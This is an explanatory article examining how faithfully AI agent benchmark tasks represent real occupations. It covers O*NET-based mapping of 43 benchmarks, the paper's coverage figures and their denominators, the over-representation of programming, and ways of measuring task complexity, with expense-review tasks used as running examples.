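# How well AI agent benchmark tasks represent real work

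## What it means for a benchmark task to represent real work

An AI agent is an AI system that works toward a goal by repeatedly observing an environment, such as a web browser or a computer desktop, and using tools to act in it. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a set scoring method. Many recent benchmarks draw their tasks from paid work and are labeled by occupation or field, such as accounting, legal work or software engineering. People then treat the scores as evidence about which parts of those jobs agents can do. How well the scores support such conclusions depends on how much of the job the tasks include, because a task can be named after a job and still lack most of what makes that job hard.

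### What one task consists of

Older AI benchmarks mostly test a single step. A model labels a sentence or writes a short answer, and a program compares the result with a stored answer. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) contrasts these with agent benchmarks, where the system has to plan, use tools and adapt over many steps, and is scored on the outcome of the whole task.

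A benchmark task consists of instructions, any accompanying files, an environment for the agent to act in, and a grader. The grader turns the agent's output into a score and can be a set of automatic tests, a rubric, an AI judge or a panel of human experts.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built a benchmark of 175 such tasks around an imaginary software firm. The firm has its own code repository, shared drive, project tracker and chat server, and language models play the agent's colleagues. In one finance task the agent has to complete a section of a US tax form. The instructions point to two data files and a guide to the form, and tell the agent to ask the finance director, by name, about anything ambiguous. The grader awards five points if all 16 answers on the form are right and three points if the agent contacted the right director about two ambiguous questions.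 The overall score follows a formula:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent that gets all 16 answers right without writing to the director therefore scores 0.5 × 5/8, or about 31%, although its form may be identical to one that earned full marks. The people who wrote the task decided that asking the director was part of the work. They also decided to provide the names of the files and the director, which an employee given the same form might have had to find out.

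### How jobs break down into tasks

Judging whether a task represents a job requires a description of the job. Labor economists commonly treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) adopts this view and adds that the tasks in one occupation can belong to different lines of work, each with its own standard of competence.

Benchmark researchers usually take the task bundles for U.S. occupations from O*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors. The August 2026 release covers 1,016 occupations and has 18,838 task statements, each a short description of something workers in one occupation do. The database has data from job holders and experts on the job for 912 of the occupations, according to its *What's New?* page (2026).

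Above the task statements sit three levels of work activities that recur across occupations: 2,087 detailed ones, 332 intermediate ones and 41 general ones. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), an audit of which tasks agents could automate or assist with, gives an example. The statement "Compile financial data to prepare quarterly budget reports" falls under the detailed activity of preparing financial documents, reports or budgets, and that in turn falls under the general activity "Documenting/Recording Information". Wang and colleagues call the 41 general activities skills, and the database's 23 job families, such as management or legal occupations, work domains. (The database has separate lists under the heading of skills, with entries such as active learning. Wang and colleagues set these aside as too far from anything a worker can be seen doing.)

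O*NET also rates the importance of tasks and activities out of 100. For *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, checking figures, postings and documents for correct entry, accuracy and proper codes is rated 92, coding documents according to company procedures 83, and reconciling or reporting discrepancies 82. Working with computers is the highest-rated general activity at 87, but maintaining relationships with other people (74) and communicating with supervisors, peers or subordinates (71) are not far below. Two thirds of respondents report constant contact with others, and about three quarters face strict deadlines at least once a week.

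An importance score of 92 doesn't measure the share of working time a task takes. A task statement is also only a sentence long, so it leaves out how the clerk gets the documents, whom the clerk has to ask, and what happens when a receipt is missing.

### Relevance and representativeness

Wang and colleagues use this database to sort the tasks of 43 agent benchmarks into domains and skills. They caution that a task that fits a domain or skill is relevant to work, but is representative only if it also keeps the "realistic scope, context, and complexity" of that work. Many benchmark tasks are simplified versions that do not. On their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, they describe some tasks as resembling real work on the surface but requiring little knowledge of the field or only a narrow set of skills.

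Tasks in the same domain can require different work. *WorkArena++* (2024), a benchmark of 682 knowledge-work tasks, includes some on managing a company's expense records. One version of an expense task tells the agent to open a certain module of a certain application and delete the lines with duplicated descriptions, keeping one. In a harder version, the instruction is just "Please complete the following task." The agent has to read a ticket on its starting page, go to an article in the company's knowledge base, remember the expense rules there and apply them. A classification by domain would put both versions under expense management, although only the harder one requires the agent to find out what the rules are.

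The word "representative" is confusing because people use it for two different things. A set of tasks has a representative mix if each kind of task makes up the same share of the set as it does of the work. People also call a single task representative when it has high fidelity to the piece of work it stands for. Much of Wang and colleagues' paper is about mix, including their best-known finding, that benchmarks heavily over-represent programming. Their warning about relevance concerns fidelity.

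A benchmark can match a job's mix of work without reproducing the work faithfully, or the reverse. Suppose a clerk spends half the week coding transactions, 30% chasing discrepancies and 20% preparing reports. One developer writes a quiz of 100 short questions in those proportions, such as which category a train ticket belongs to, which of two totals is wrong, and which heading goes on a report. Another developer takes 100 real batches of transactions, gives the agent the company's ledger, its policy documents and colleagues to write to, and asks it only to code the transactions. The quiz matches the mix exactly but has almost no fidelity, and an agent could score 100% on it without being able to do any part of the clerk's job. The ledger tasks are faithful but cover only half of the week, so a high score on them is good evidence that an agent can code transactions but doesn't show whether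 it can prepare reports.

An unrepresentative mix of tasks is easier to fix than tasks that leave out parts of the real work. If a benchmark contains at least some good tasks of each kind, anyone can reweight the results to match a given job, but reweighting can't make up for what the individual tasks omit.

### An example: checking expense categories

One task near the center of the clerk's job is checking that each of a company's transactions has the right expense category. A test version might consist of a spreadsheet with 40 transactions, a one-page list of categories, an instruction to correct any transactions that are in the wrong category, and a program that compares the corrected column with an answer key. The task is clearly relevant to the job, since checking postings for proper codes is part of the task statement with an importance of 92.

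The employee's version starts earlier, with finding out which transactions are due for review, where they are, and which edition of the policy is in force. The evidence for each line may be scattered or missing. Macalester College's *Workday Support*, a guide for the college's staff, requires an itemized receipt for every purchase on a college card, and asks staff to reconcile purchases promptly so that each ends up in the right category and under the right cost center, grant or project. The category is one of several codes that must all be right, and a dinner receipt does not always show which project the dinner was for, though the person who ate it knows.

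The category can also affect who reviews an expense. At the University of Virginia, supplier invoice requests in three spend categories, covering student reimbursements and travel by students and non-employees, go to a specialist for approval (UVA Finance, 2023), so a wrong code can send the request to the wrong person. At Macalester, an expense report goes to the managers of the budgets it touches, and each reviews only their own part. An employee who finds an error may therefore have to persuade someone else to fix it, or may lack the authority to change it, while new transactions keep arriving and the end of the month approaches.

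Finally, the employee has to leave behind a work product. For the test program, this is a column of categories. An auditor six months later needs to see which entries changed, and will probably want to know why and on whose authority. Hua and colleagues say of databases in general that nobody downstream can audit an update that does not log which fields it altered.

### Hiring tests and the meaning of a score

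Employers have long faced the same question about job applicants. One way to find out whether an applicant can do a job is a work-sample test, in which the applicant does a piece of it. To choose the piece, the employer first does a job analysis, a study of what the job consists of and which parts matter most. The US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), set out when the content of such a test is enough to show that it is valid. The test has to be a representative sample of the job's content, in both mix and fidelity. On mix, the behaviors in the test should be critical to the job or make up most of it. On fidelity, the test's setting, level and complexity "should closely approximate the work situation", and the less they do, the more the employer needs other evidence, such as a statistical link between test scores and later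 performance. The Guidelines do not accept content as evidence of validity for tests of general traits such as judgment or common sense. A separate provision, *No assumption of validity* (2016), rules out inferring a test's validity from its "name or descriptive labels".

(The Guidelines may not survive much longer as law. The US Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its hiring regulations after a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 found them unlawful, as OPM (2026) announced, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal to rescind them altogether. The objection is to liability for hiring practices that disadvantage one group more than another. It has nothing to do with what makes a good sample of a job.)

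A hiring test can leave out basic office skills more safely than an agent benchmark can. An applicant who codes 40 transactions correctly can almost certainly also open a shared drive and write to a colleague. The same inference is much weaker for agents, because their abilities do not cluster the way people's do. Xu and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 did better on software engineering than on administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier, such as collecting information from several colleagues and filling in a spreadsheet. Newer models score much higher, but a tester still cannot assume that an agent has ordinary office abilities just because it has specialized ones.

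Psychologists who study testing frame the problem more generally, and Hua and colleagues summarize two of them, Messick and Kane. Messick defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores, not as a property of the test. Kane breaks that interpretation into a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. For the expense task, the chain might be: the agent's column matched the answer key on 38 of 40 lines; it would do about as well on other spreadsheets of this kind; it would do about as well on a company's live records; it can take over expense review; it can do a bookkeeping clerk's job. The test supports the first claim, and testing on more spreadsheets would support the second. Support for the remaining claims depends on what the spreadsheet left out.

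A simplified task can still be a good test. If a company wants an agent to make a first pass over a clean export, with a clerk to follow up on doubtful lines, then the spreadsheet test is close to the real use, and a score of 38 out of 40 roughly reflects how well the agent would do that job. The score becomes misleading when it is used to support claims about more work than the tasks cover. Raji and colleagues criticized AI benchmarks on these grounds in 2021, and Hua and colleagues cite them for the point that a benchmark may sample a small fraction of an occupation and still be named after the whole profession. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own benchmark, stating that it does not cover the full range of tasks in any occupation and cautioning against using it alone to predict whether a job will be automated.

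A developer who turns the clerk's expense review into a test can simplify it in several ways. The developer can reduce the task to a few steps that use a single skill, and keep only cases with one clear answer that two accountants would agree on. The instructions can include the files and rules that the clerk would have had to find. The data can be clean, mistakes easy to undo, and the company's unwritten habits irrelevant. The test can leave out colleagues and approvers, and use a ledger that doesn't change while the agent works. The grader can check only the column of categories and ignore everything else the clerk would have had to produce.

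## Mapping benchmark tasks to occupations and skills

A researcher has to decide which job a benchmark task belongs to before asking how much of that job the task leaves out. Some benchmark developers sort their tasks by occupation, others by industry or by the software involved, and some don't sort them at all. To compare or combine benchmarks, a researcher has to put all of their tasks into one set of categories.

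Several groups have used O*NET for this, mostly starting from jobs rather than from AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* began with 18,796 task statements in 923 occupations. It kept a statement if workers do the task more than monthly and a language model judged that the occupation mainly involves computers and that a worker could finish the task on one. That left 2,131 statements in 287 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started from 44 occupations and asked experienced professionals to write tasks based on their own work and match each one to O*NET's statements for their occupation.

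Wang and colleagues instead started with 43 existing agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, and identified where in the labor market each task falls. They included benchmarks in which the agent acts in an interactive environment and at least some of the tasks correspond to real work. This rule excludes single-step tests, so a field can look neglected in their results even if it has many older question-and-answer benchmarks. They acknowledge that many of the neglected fields have good single-step tests of small subtasks.

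### The two taxonomies

The domain taxonomy is a tree. O*NET's 23 job families form the first level, and below them are 743 occupations and 5,806 task statements that involve using a computer. For example, one path goes from business and financial operations to accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. The tree includes families that consist mostly of physical work. Wang and colleagues kept O*NET's official families because they wanted categories that come from human work. They contrast this with a 2025 study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, in which Handa and colleagues used O*NET data but let a language model build the hierarchy with little human supervision.

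The skill taxonomy has three levels, with 4, 9 and 41 categories. The top level contains information input, interacting with others, mental processes and work output. For example, interacting with others includes communicating and interacting, which in turn includes "Communicating with Supervisors, Peers, or Subordinates". O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* defines this last category as providing information to those people by phone, in writing or in person.

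The 41 skills are the broadest of O*NET's three levels of work activities, although Wang and colleagues call them fine-grained. Singulariki's *Getting Information* page, which republishes O*NET data, lists 23 intermediate activities under that skill, including interviewing people, collecting information about patients, investigating criminal matters and studying the details of artistic productions. A benchmark task that needs one web search therefore counts as the same skill as a task that needs a dozen interviews.

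The categories may also be out of date. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares how people and agents carry out the same tasks, cautions that some occupations may have changed since O*NET described them, and that new ones may have appeared.

### How a language model assigned the tasks

For each task, Wang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 the task's instruction and the taxonomy as a flat list, and asked for every path the task covers. In one task from The Agent Company, the simulated software firm, the agent has to review and validate the expense categories of the company's transactions. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, a news article that describes the paper's charts, the model placed this task under both business and financial operations and office and administrative support, with skills under all four top-level headings.

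GPT-5 judged each task from its instruction, without seeing the files, the environment or the grader. A skill therefore counts if the instruction implies it, whether or not the score depends on it. For example, a task that tells the agent to consult a colleague about unclear receipts can count as requiring interaction with others, even if the grader only compares a column of categories with an answer key.

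The model found a valid domain path for 91.2% of tasks and a valid skill path for 95.5%. It returned no path for most of the rest.

GPT-5 read a sample of 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. Two thirds of the full set comes from three benchmarks: ColBench (20,020 automatically generated collaboration tasks), WorkArena (16,833 tasks in business software) and WebShop (12,251 tasks in a simulated online store). Because many tasks in large benchmarks are near-duplicates, Wang and colleagues drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when a new batch raised coverage by less than 0.1. Most of the larger benchmarks have exactly 300 tasks in the sample.

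To test the stopping rule, they ran it on 500 random orderings of each benchmark's sampled tasks. On average it stopped after about 14 tasks for WebShop and 8 for TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip itineraries. GDPval's 220 tasks ran out before the rule stopped, which suggests that its tasks are more varied and that a larger set would have covered more categories. The sampling is a sensible way to find which categories a benchmark covers. It is less suited to measuring how tasks are distributed, because WebShop and GAIA each contribute 300 tasks even though WebShop has 12,251 and GAIA has 466. Any percentage of benchmark tasks reported for a field therefore describes this sample, and the percentage among all 72,342 tasks could be quite different.

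### The human checks

The paper describes the human check of GPT-5's assignments twice, and the descriptions differ. In the main text, the check covers 90 tasks drawn at random across benchmarks, and two annotators and the model agree at rates of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students grade 20 tasks from each benchmark, which would be roughly 850 tasks, and the model agrees with them 92% of the time on domains and 93% on skills. These could be two separate checks or two accounts of the same one, and the paper does not explain the difference.

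The gap between the two sets of figures is small given that a sample of 90 has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A larger concern is that the annotators appear to have graded the model's assignments instead of making their own. People who see a plausible answer first are more likely to accept it, so the agreement rates may be somewhat too high.

The remaining disagreements came mostly from vague instructions. For example, the task "build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its content or to computing because someone has to program it. Such cases were concentrated in ColBench and GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose AI assistants. Both rank near the top for domain coverage, so some of the broadest benchmarks in the study also have the least certain assignments.

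### What the coverage figures count

Coverage is the share of a taxonomy that a set of tasks touches at least once. Wang and colleagues define it in terms of paths:

coverage = number of different paths the tasks touch ÷ number of paths in the taxonomy

The study's description of its domain taxonomy implies that each path runs from a job family to a single task statement, which would make 5,806 paths. The published figures don't fit that number. Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, has nine tasks in the study and a domain coverage of 21.7%, so those tasks would have to cover 1,260 paths, or 140 each. Counting occupations instead of task statements only reduces the discrepancy, because the nine tasks would still have to touch about 161 of the 743 occupations.

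However, 21.7% is 5 out of 23, and every domain figure in the paper's table of benchmarks is a whole number of 23rds, so the figures almost certainly count job families. All but three of the skill figures are whole numbers of 41sts. The exceptions are TravelPlanner's 44.4%, DeepPlanning's 33.3% and Behavior-1K's 22.2%. These match 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, which suggests that they are based on the middle level of the skill taxonomy, which has nine categories.

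| Benchmark | Tasks mapped | Job families | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 24 of 41 (58.5%) |
| GAIA | 300 | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |
| The Agent Company | 175 | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 23 of 41 (56.1%) |
| Behavior-1K | 50 | 9 of 23 (39.1%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 5 of 23 (21.7%) | 7 of 41 (17.1%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 300 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 41 (29.3%) |
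| TravelPlanner | 300 | 2 of 23 (8.7%) | 4 of 9 (44.4%) |
| All 43 benchmarks | 10,288 | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) |

Because of these denominators, the coverage figures show much less than they appear to. The 56.5% for all benchmarks means that the sampled tasks match work in 13 of the 23 job families. If one benchmark task resembles something a paralegal does, the whole legal family counts as covered, including judges and lawyers. The figure therefore does not mean that the benchmarks include more than half of what people do at work, or even half of the 5,806 computer tasks in the taxonomy.

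The mixed denominators also make some comparisons misleading. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, covers 18 of the 41 skills, or 43.9%. TravelPlanner could cover as few as four skills, yet its reported skill coverage is slightly higher, at 44.4%.

Counting whole families also makes coverage sensitive to mistakes. In the human checks, the error rate of the domain assignments was 8% or 9%. If GPT-5 wrongly assigns one task to a family that no other task in the benchmark is assigned to, that benchmark's domain coverage rises by 4.3 percentage points. Missed assignments matter less because they lower coverage only if no other task is assigned to the same family.

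### Why GDPval covers both most and less than half

Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval covers the majority of O*NET's work activities for each occupation it includes, while Wang and colleagues give it a domain coverage of 47.8%. Both can be right, because the first claim is about the share of each occupation's activities that appear in GDPval's tasks, and the second is about the share of the 23 job families that appear.

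OpenAI's method of choosing the 44 occupations keeps the number of families low. It started with the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then took the occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's work was digital. Families such as construction, food preparation and cleaning were unlikely to pass that filter. Wang and colleagues also mapped only the 220 of 1,320 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, five per occupation. Even so, GDPval maps to more skills than any other benchmark in the study and ties with GAIA for the most domains.

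Neither figure shows how much of a single occupation a benchmark tests unless its developers publish the count for each occupation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which describes a benchmark of business cases, reports these counts using O*NET's 332 intermediate activities. Its 114 items for economists cover 2 of the occupation's 10 relevant activities, and its 117 items for purchasing coordinators cover 1 of 10. The AI systems scored 0.88 on the economist items and 0.83 on the purchasing coordinator items. Without the activity counts, a reader could easily mistake 0.83 for a score on purchasing coordination as a whole.

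### Which fields the benchmarks neglect

Wang and colleagues also counted how many sampled tasks map to each domain. The counts add up to 19,179, more than the number of tasks, so the researchers appear to have counted a task once for each domain it belongs to. Of these assignments, 8,622 (45%) are in computer and mathematical occupations, according to values The Decoder reports from the paper's chart. Very few are in management, legal work, or architecture and engineering, although Wang and colleagues classify most of the work in all three as digital.

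| Job family | Share of benchmark assignments | Share of US jobs, May 2024 | Share of work that is digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45% | 3.4% | not reported |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.1% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 71% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 70% |

The job shares here come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*. Wang and colleagues also used the Bureau's 2024 data, but they put computing at 7.6% of employment, more than twice the official 3.4%. Their chart shows 5.2 million people in computing, close to the 5.26 million in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers May 2025. But 5.2 million is 7.6% of only about 68 million, and the Bureau counts 155 million jobs. They may have divided by digital labor alone, since they also estimate how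 much of each occupation's employment is digital, but the paper does not state the denominator.

Correcting the figure strengthens their case. Measured against 7.6%, computing has about six times its share of employment in the benchmarks. Measured against 3.4%, it has about 13 times. (The Bureau's survey leaves out the self-employed, the armed forces, private households and most of farming, so the true share could differ a little.)

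The paper also weights each domain by pay, multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by its median salary. This matters most for management. In the Bureau's figures for May 2025, which give mean rather than median pay, management has 7.2% of jobs and about 15% of all wages, while computing has 3.4% of jobs and about 6% of wages. So benchmarks under-represent management even more by pay than by employment, and over-represent computing somewhat less.

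The 45% share for computing overstates how much of the sample is programming in the ordinary sense. Wang and colleagues describe the concentration in computing as mainly programming tasks, but the eight software-engineering benchmarks in their table contribute only about 2,600 of the sampled tasks, compared with 8,622 computing assignments. Either GPT-5 also classified many web, office and science tasks as computing, or it gave some tasks several computing paths, each counted separately. Neither possibility explains away the low counts for management and law, roughly 270 and 60 assignments.

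The other is the digital share, which is based on a language model's labeling of each O*NET task statement as either digital or physical. Much of a manager's work is neither, such as settling a dispute between two employees or persuading a supplier to wait for payment. A model that must choose will probably label a lot of this work digital because it isn't manual. The 88% figure for management is therefore better evidence that the work isn't manual than that an agent at a computer could do it.

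### The two most-tested skills

Wang and colleagues report a similar imbalance in skills. Benchmarks concentrate on "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which they say together represent less than 5% of US employment. However, their individual figures of 3.1% and 2.4% add up to 5.5%, slightly more than they state.

The bigger problem is what such a percentage means. The authors calculate a weighted employment for each skill:

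weighted employment of a skill = sum over all occupations of (number of workers × importance of the skill in that occupation)

They then express each skill's result as a share of the total for all 41 skills. Because nearly every job uses many skills, the total counts each worker many times, and each skill's share is small. If every worker in the country considered all 41 skills equally important, each skill's share would be 1/41, or 2.4%, even though everyone used it. A skill twice as important as each of the other 40 in every job would have a share of 2/42, or 4.8%.

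By this standard, working with computers is an average skill and getting information is more important than average. O*NET's importance ratings support the same conclusion. Singulariki reports that getting information averages 4.22 out of 5 across 894 occupations, close to the top of all 41 activities. Wang and colleagues warn that their estimates do not represent the number of workers who use a skill. But the phrase "less than 5% of employment" is easy to read that way, and The Decoder wrote in a section heading that agents cover under five percent of the skills workers need.

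The benchmark counts still show an imbalance. According to The Decoder's description of the chart, 6,840 tasks involve working with computers, while none involve guiding and motivating subordinates or developing teams. Very few involve communicating with supervisors, which is important in a large share of jobs. Six of the 41 skills do not appear in any sampled task. The computer count is high partly because of the choice of benchmarks, since most of the agents in the study act through a browser, a desktop or a command line. Even a good benchmark of legal work would add to that count. The missing skills are more informative, because a task done on a computer could also require the agent to negotiate with someone or coordinate a team.

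*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public AI benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that they covered 24. The other 17 were physical and managerial. Wang and colleagues found that 35 were covered, probably in part because the benchmarks they chose include simulated social situations and two sets of physical tasks. In both mappings, managing people is among the activities AI developers test least.

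### The case for testing software work

An over-representation of 13 to 1 is a defect only if benchmarks should resemble the labor market, and there are reasons for them not to. An agent that programs well can also build a financial model, clean a hospital's records or automate a monthly report, and Wang and colleagues accept that progress in software engineering could speed up work in many other fields. Code is also easy to grade, because a program can run it and check the result, whereas an expert has to read legal advice or a reorganization plan, and the consequences may take months to appear. Wang and colleagues credit the focus on easily checked tasks with rapid progress in methods.

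Benchmarks could also aim to resemble the work people currently give to agents, and by that measure they look much less skewed. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions in which software development made up nearly 50% of agents' tool calls through the company's public interface, close to computing's 45% of benchmark assignments. But this comparison is partly circular. People use agents for programming because agents are good at it, and agents are good at it partly because developers have spent years building tests and training tasks for it.

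Wang and colleagues answer that general software benchmarks do not capture the particulars of other fields. In their view, convenience has shaped the mix of benchmarks more than employment or economic value, which risks steering development away from the areas where agents could do the most good. They recommend that new benchmarks either cover many domains or target neglected, highly digital ones such as management and law.

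The argument from usefulness and the reply to it are mostly about different questions. Developers have a good reason to build many software benchmarks, because software is useful. But that doesn't justify treating a software score as evidence about legal or administrative work, especially since Xu and colleagues found a gap between agents' programming and their office work. For example, an agent that can write a program to sort contracts by renewal date may still miss a clause that changes the date.

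### One shallow task counts as much as a hundred deep ones

A developer could follow the advice to broaden coverage with very little work. Writing one simple question for each of the 23 job families would give a benchmark 100% domain coverage, more than twice GDPval's, even though a person could answer all the questions in an afternoon. Adding a hundred week-long projects to a family the benchmark already includes would not increase its domain coverage.

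In the published figures, Behavior-1K, a benchmark of household activities for simulated robots, covers nine job families with 50 tasks. The Agent Company covers seven with 175 tasks that involve a working company's files, software and staff. Wang and colleagues caution that instructions in robotics benchmarks are often simple templates, such as "pick up trash", that represent physical jobs poorly. Such an instruction can still map to a job family, and it then counts as much toward coverage as a day of a janitor's work would.

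Mapping whole benchmarks makes the problem worse. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* counts 21 benchmarks toward the activity "Assisting and Caring for Others", which O*NET defines as giving people personal assistance, medical attention or emotional support. Nine of the 21 are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. A nurse needs to know many of the answers to its medical questions, but a model can get them all right without assisting anyone.

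## Counting the domains, skills and steps in a task

Wang and colleagues use two counts to describe single tasks rather than whole benchmarks. Domain breadth is the number of job families a task maps to, which they treat as a sign of how much background knowledge the task requires. Skill breadth is the number of the 41 skills it maps to, which they treat as a sign of how involved the procedure is. This is reasonable, because someone who has to find a rule, judge a case by it, write to a colleague and record the outcome usually has more to get right than someone who only has to find the rule. But both counts are proxies, and two tasks with the same counts can differ greatly.

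### How broad the tasks are

Most benchmark tasks (77.1%) map to more than one domain, but only 8.5% map to more than three. The number of skills per task varies more, with 27.0% of tasks needing one skill, about 40% needing two or three, and 32.6% needing four or more.

A task assigned to two domains does not necessarily require knowledge of both. A request to repair a clinic's appointment page, for example, could map to both computing and healthcare without requiring any medical knowledge. The 10,288 sampled tasks have 19,179 domain assignments, or about 1.9 per task. That is close to the lowest average possible if 77.1% of tasks have at least two domains and 8.5% have at least four, so nearly all the tasks with two or three domains must have exactly two. One of the two is usually computing. If the 8,622 computing assignments all belong to different tasks, at least three quarters of the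 multi-domain tasks include computing.

Some benchmarks can contain only narrow tasks, because no task can map to more categories than its whole benchmark does. According to Wang and colleagues' coverage figures, all the sampled tasks in SWT-Bench, which asks agents to write tests for software bugs, fall within one job family. CORE-Bench, whose 45 tasks ask agents to reproduce the computations in published research, covers only 2 of the 41 skills, so none of its tasks can involve more than two. By contrast, some GDPval tasks span more than three domains, and The Agent Company's expense review task involves four or more skills.

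Wang and colleagues connect this difference to how the tasks were created. Tasks written by people, as in GDPval and The Agent Company, often combine several domains and skills, while many automatically generated benchmarks, such as ColBench, have low counts per task. Yet ColBench's sampled tasks together cover 20 of the 41 skills, nearly as many as The Agent Company's 23, so breadth and coverage need separate figures. Wang and colleagues regard human-written tasks as the gold standard, but advise developers who have to generate tasks automatically to start from combinations of domains and skills found in real jobs rather than from abstract templates.

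Part of the gap may come from wording, though. GPT-5 saw only the instructions, so it had more to label when they spelled out whom to ask and what to record, even though that detail makes a task easier. The instruction for the harder expense task in WorkArena++ names no skills. The same problem arises when counting steps. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes a phone-operating agent, gives the example of "Book me a ticket", which can take more than ten steps on a real screen. The agent's developers therefore have a language model trace the likely path for each request, and experts correct the model's estimates.

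### Two versions of the expense check

The check of expense categories can show what the counts do well. The sorting version is the earlier spreadsheet test, in which the agent corrects the categories of 40 transactions. In a ledger version, the instruction is to check last month's transactions against the company's expense policy, ask the purchaser wherever a receipt doesn't show what the purchase was for, and correct any errors in the ledger. One plausible set of labels is:

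| | Sorting version | Ledger version |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Office and administrative support | Office and administrative support; business and financial operations |
| Skills | Processing information; working with computers | Getting information; processing information; evaluating compliance with standards; communicating with supervisors, peers or subordinates; documenting and recording information; working with computers |
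| Count | 1 domain, 2 skills | 2 domains, 6 skills |

Another annotator might drop a skill or add a domain, but the ledger version would almost certainly still come out ahead, as it should.

Two tasks could both use the ledger version's instruction and have two domains and six skills, but require very different amounts of work. In one, the month has 12 transactions and a single unclear receipt. The purchaser replies that it was lunch with a client, the policy has a category for client lunches, and the agent changes one line. In the other, there are 600 transactions, the policy changed on the 15th, and two purchasers give conflicting accounts of a shared bill. Moving one purchase to a research grant also pushes the grant over its limit, so the agent has to reconsider purchases it has already approved. An accountant might finish the small task in ten minutes and need several days for the large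 one.

### Wood's three parts of complexity

Organizational researchers have a standard vocabulary for what separates these two tasks. Wood (1986), in *Task complexity*, described every task in terms of its products, the acts required to make them, and the information cues that those acts rely on. In the expense check, the corrected ledger is the product, looking up a rule is an act, and the date on a receipt is a cue. Wood then distinguished three kinds of complexity:

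- Component complexity depends on how many distinct acts and cues the task requires.
- Coordinative complexity depends on how the acts rely on each other, for example when one has to come before another.
- Dynamic complexity comes from changes over time in what the task requires or in how the cues relate to the product.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of chatbots and graphical displays as aids for industrial decisions, turns the first two into numbers:

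component complexity = sum, over all acts, of the number of distinct cues each act requires

coordinative complexity = number of directed links between acts

Suppose one doubtful receipt requires three acts. The agent finds the rule using two cues (the date and the type of purchase), asks the purchaser using one cue (the name on the card), and chooses a category using three cues (the rule, the purchaser's answer and the amount). Component complexity is 6. Coordinative complexity is 2, because the choice depends on both the rule and the answer. It rises to 3 if the agent has to read the rule before it knows what to ask. The researchers kept dynamic complexity close to zero by freezing the time window of their scenario.

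Skill breadth captures only part of component complexity because it counts kinds of activity. Reading one receipt and reading 600 both count as "getting information". In the large ledger task, the extra receipts add cues, the grant limit adds links between acts, and the policy change adds dynamic complexity, but none of them adds a skill. Wang and colleagues define task complexity as the number and organization of the skills and steps a task requires. They acknowledge that they mainly measure component complexity, because the other two kinds are hard to estimate reliably from a benchmark's task descriptions.

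Researchers most commonly count the acts a task requires, which is intuitive and convenient. *Towards a dynamic theory of enacted complexity* (Goh and Pentland, 2018) cites a review of more than 700 studies that refer to Wood or to a similar framework from 1988. The reviewers found only one study that measured all three of Wood's dimensions.

Benchmark developers could do better, because they have the files as well as the description. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of 388 office tasks, records which files depend on which and counts the links. About a third of its tasks have two links or fewer. These links are much closer to coordinative complexity than a list of skills is, although links between files are not exactly links between acts. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* separates requests whose parts the agent can do in any order from requests in which one part needs the result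 of another.

Adding more parts doesn't always make a task harder. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, analyzed an experiment in which 294 students set the inputs of small simulated systems to bring the outputs to a target. One system had six variables connected by six relationships, and another had twelve of each. Students controlled the larger system about as well as the smaller one. But students did much better when the system had six variables and only three relationships.

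Beckmann and Goode argue that difficulty depends on how much information a person has to consider at once. Students could deal with the larger system one variable at a time. Their theory also predicted that a system with more inputs acting on a single output would be harder, but it turned out slightly easier. By the same reasoning about information, judging 600 receipts one by one may be easier for an agent than deciding on six purchases that share one budget. The experiment tested students rather than AI agents, and an agent may lose track over 600 receipts for other reasons. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a raw total as a measure of difficulty.

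### Counting steps in recordings of agents

Wang and colleagues take their other proxy from recordings of agents at work. They count workflow steps, which are groups of actions that serve one goal, because a count of individual clicks, keystrokes and commands would mostly reflect the tools used. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, people took 981 actions per task on average and agents took 34, partly because an agent can enter a whole file in one action while a person types it phrase by phrase.

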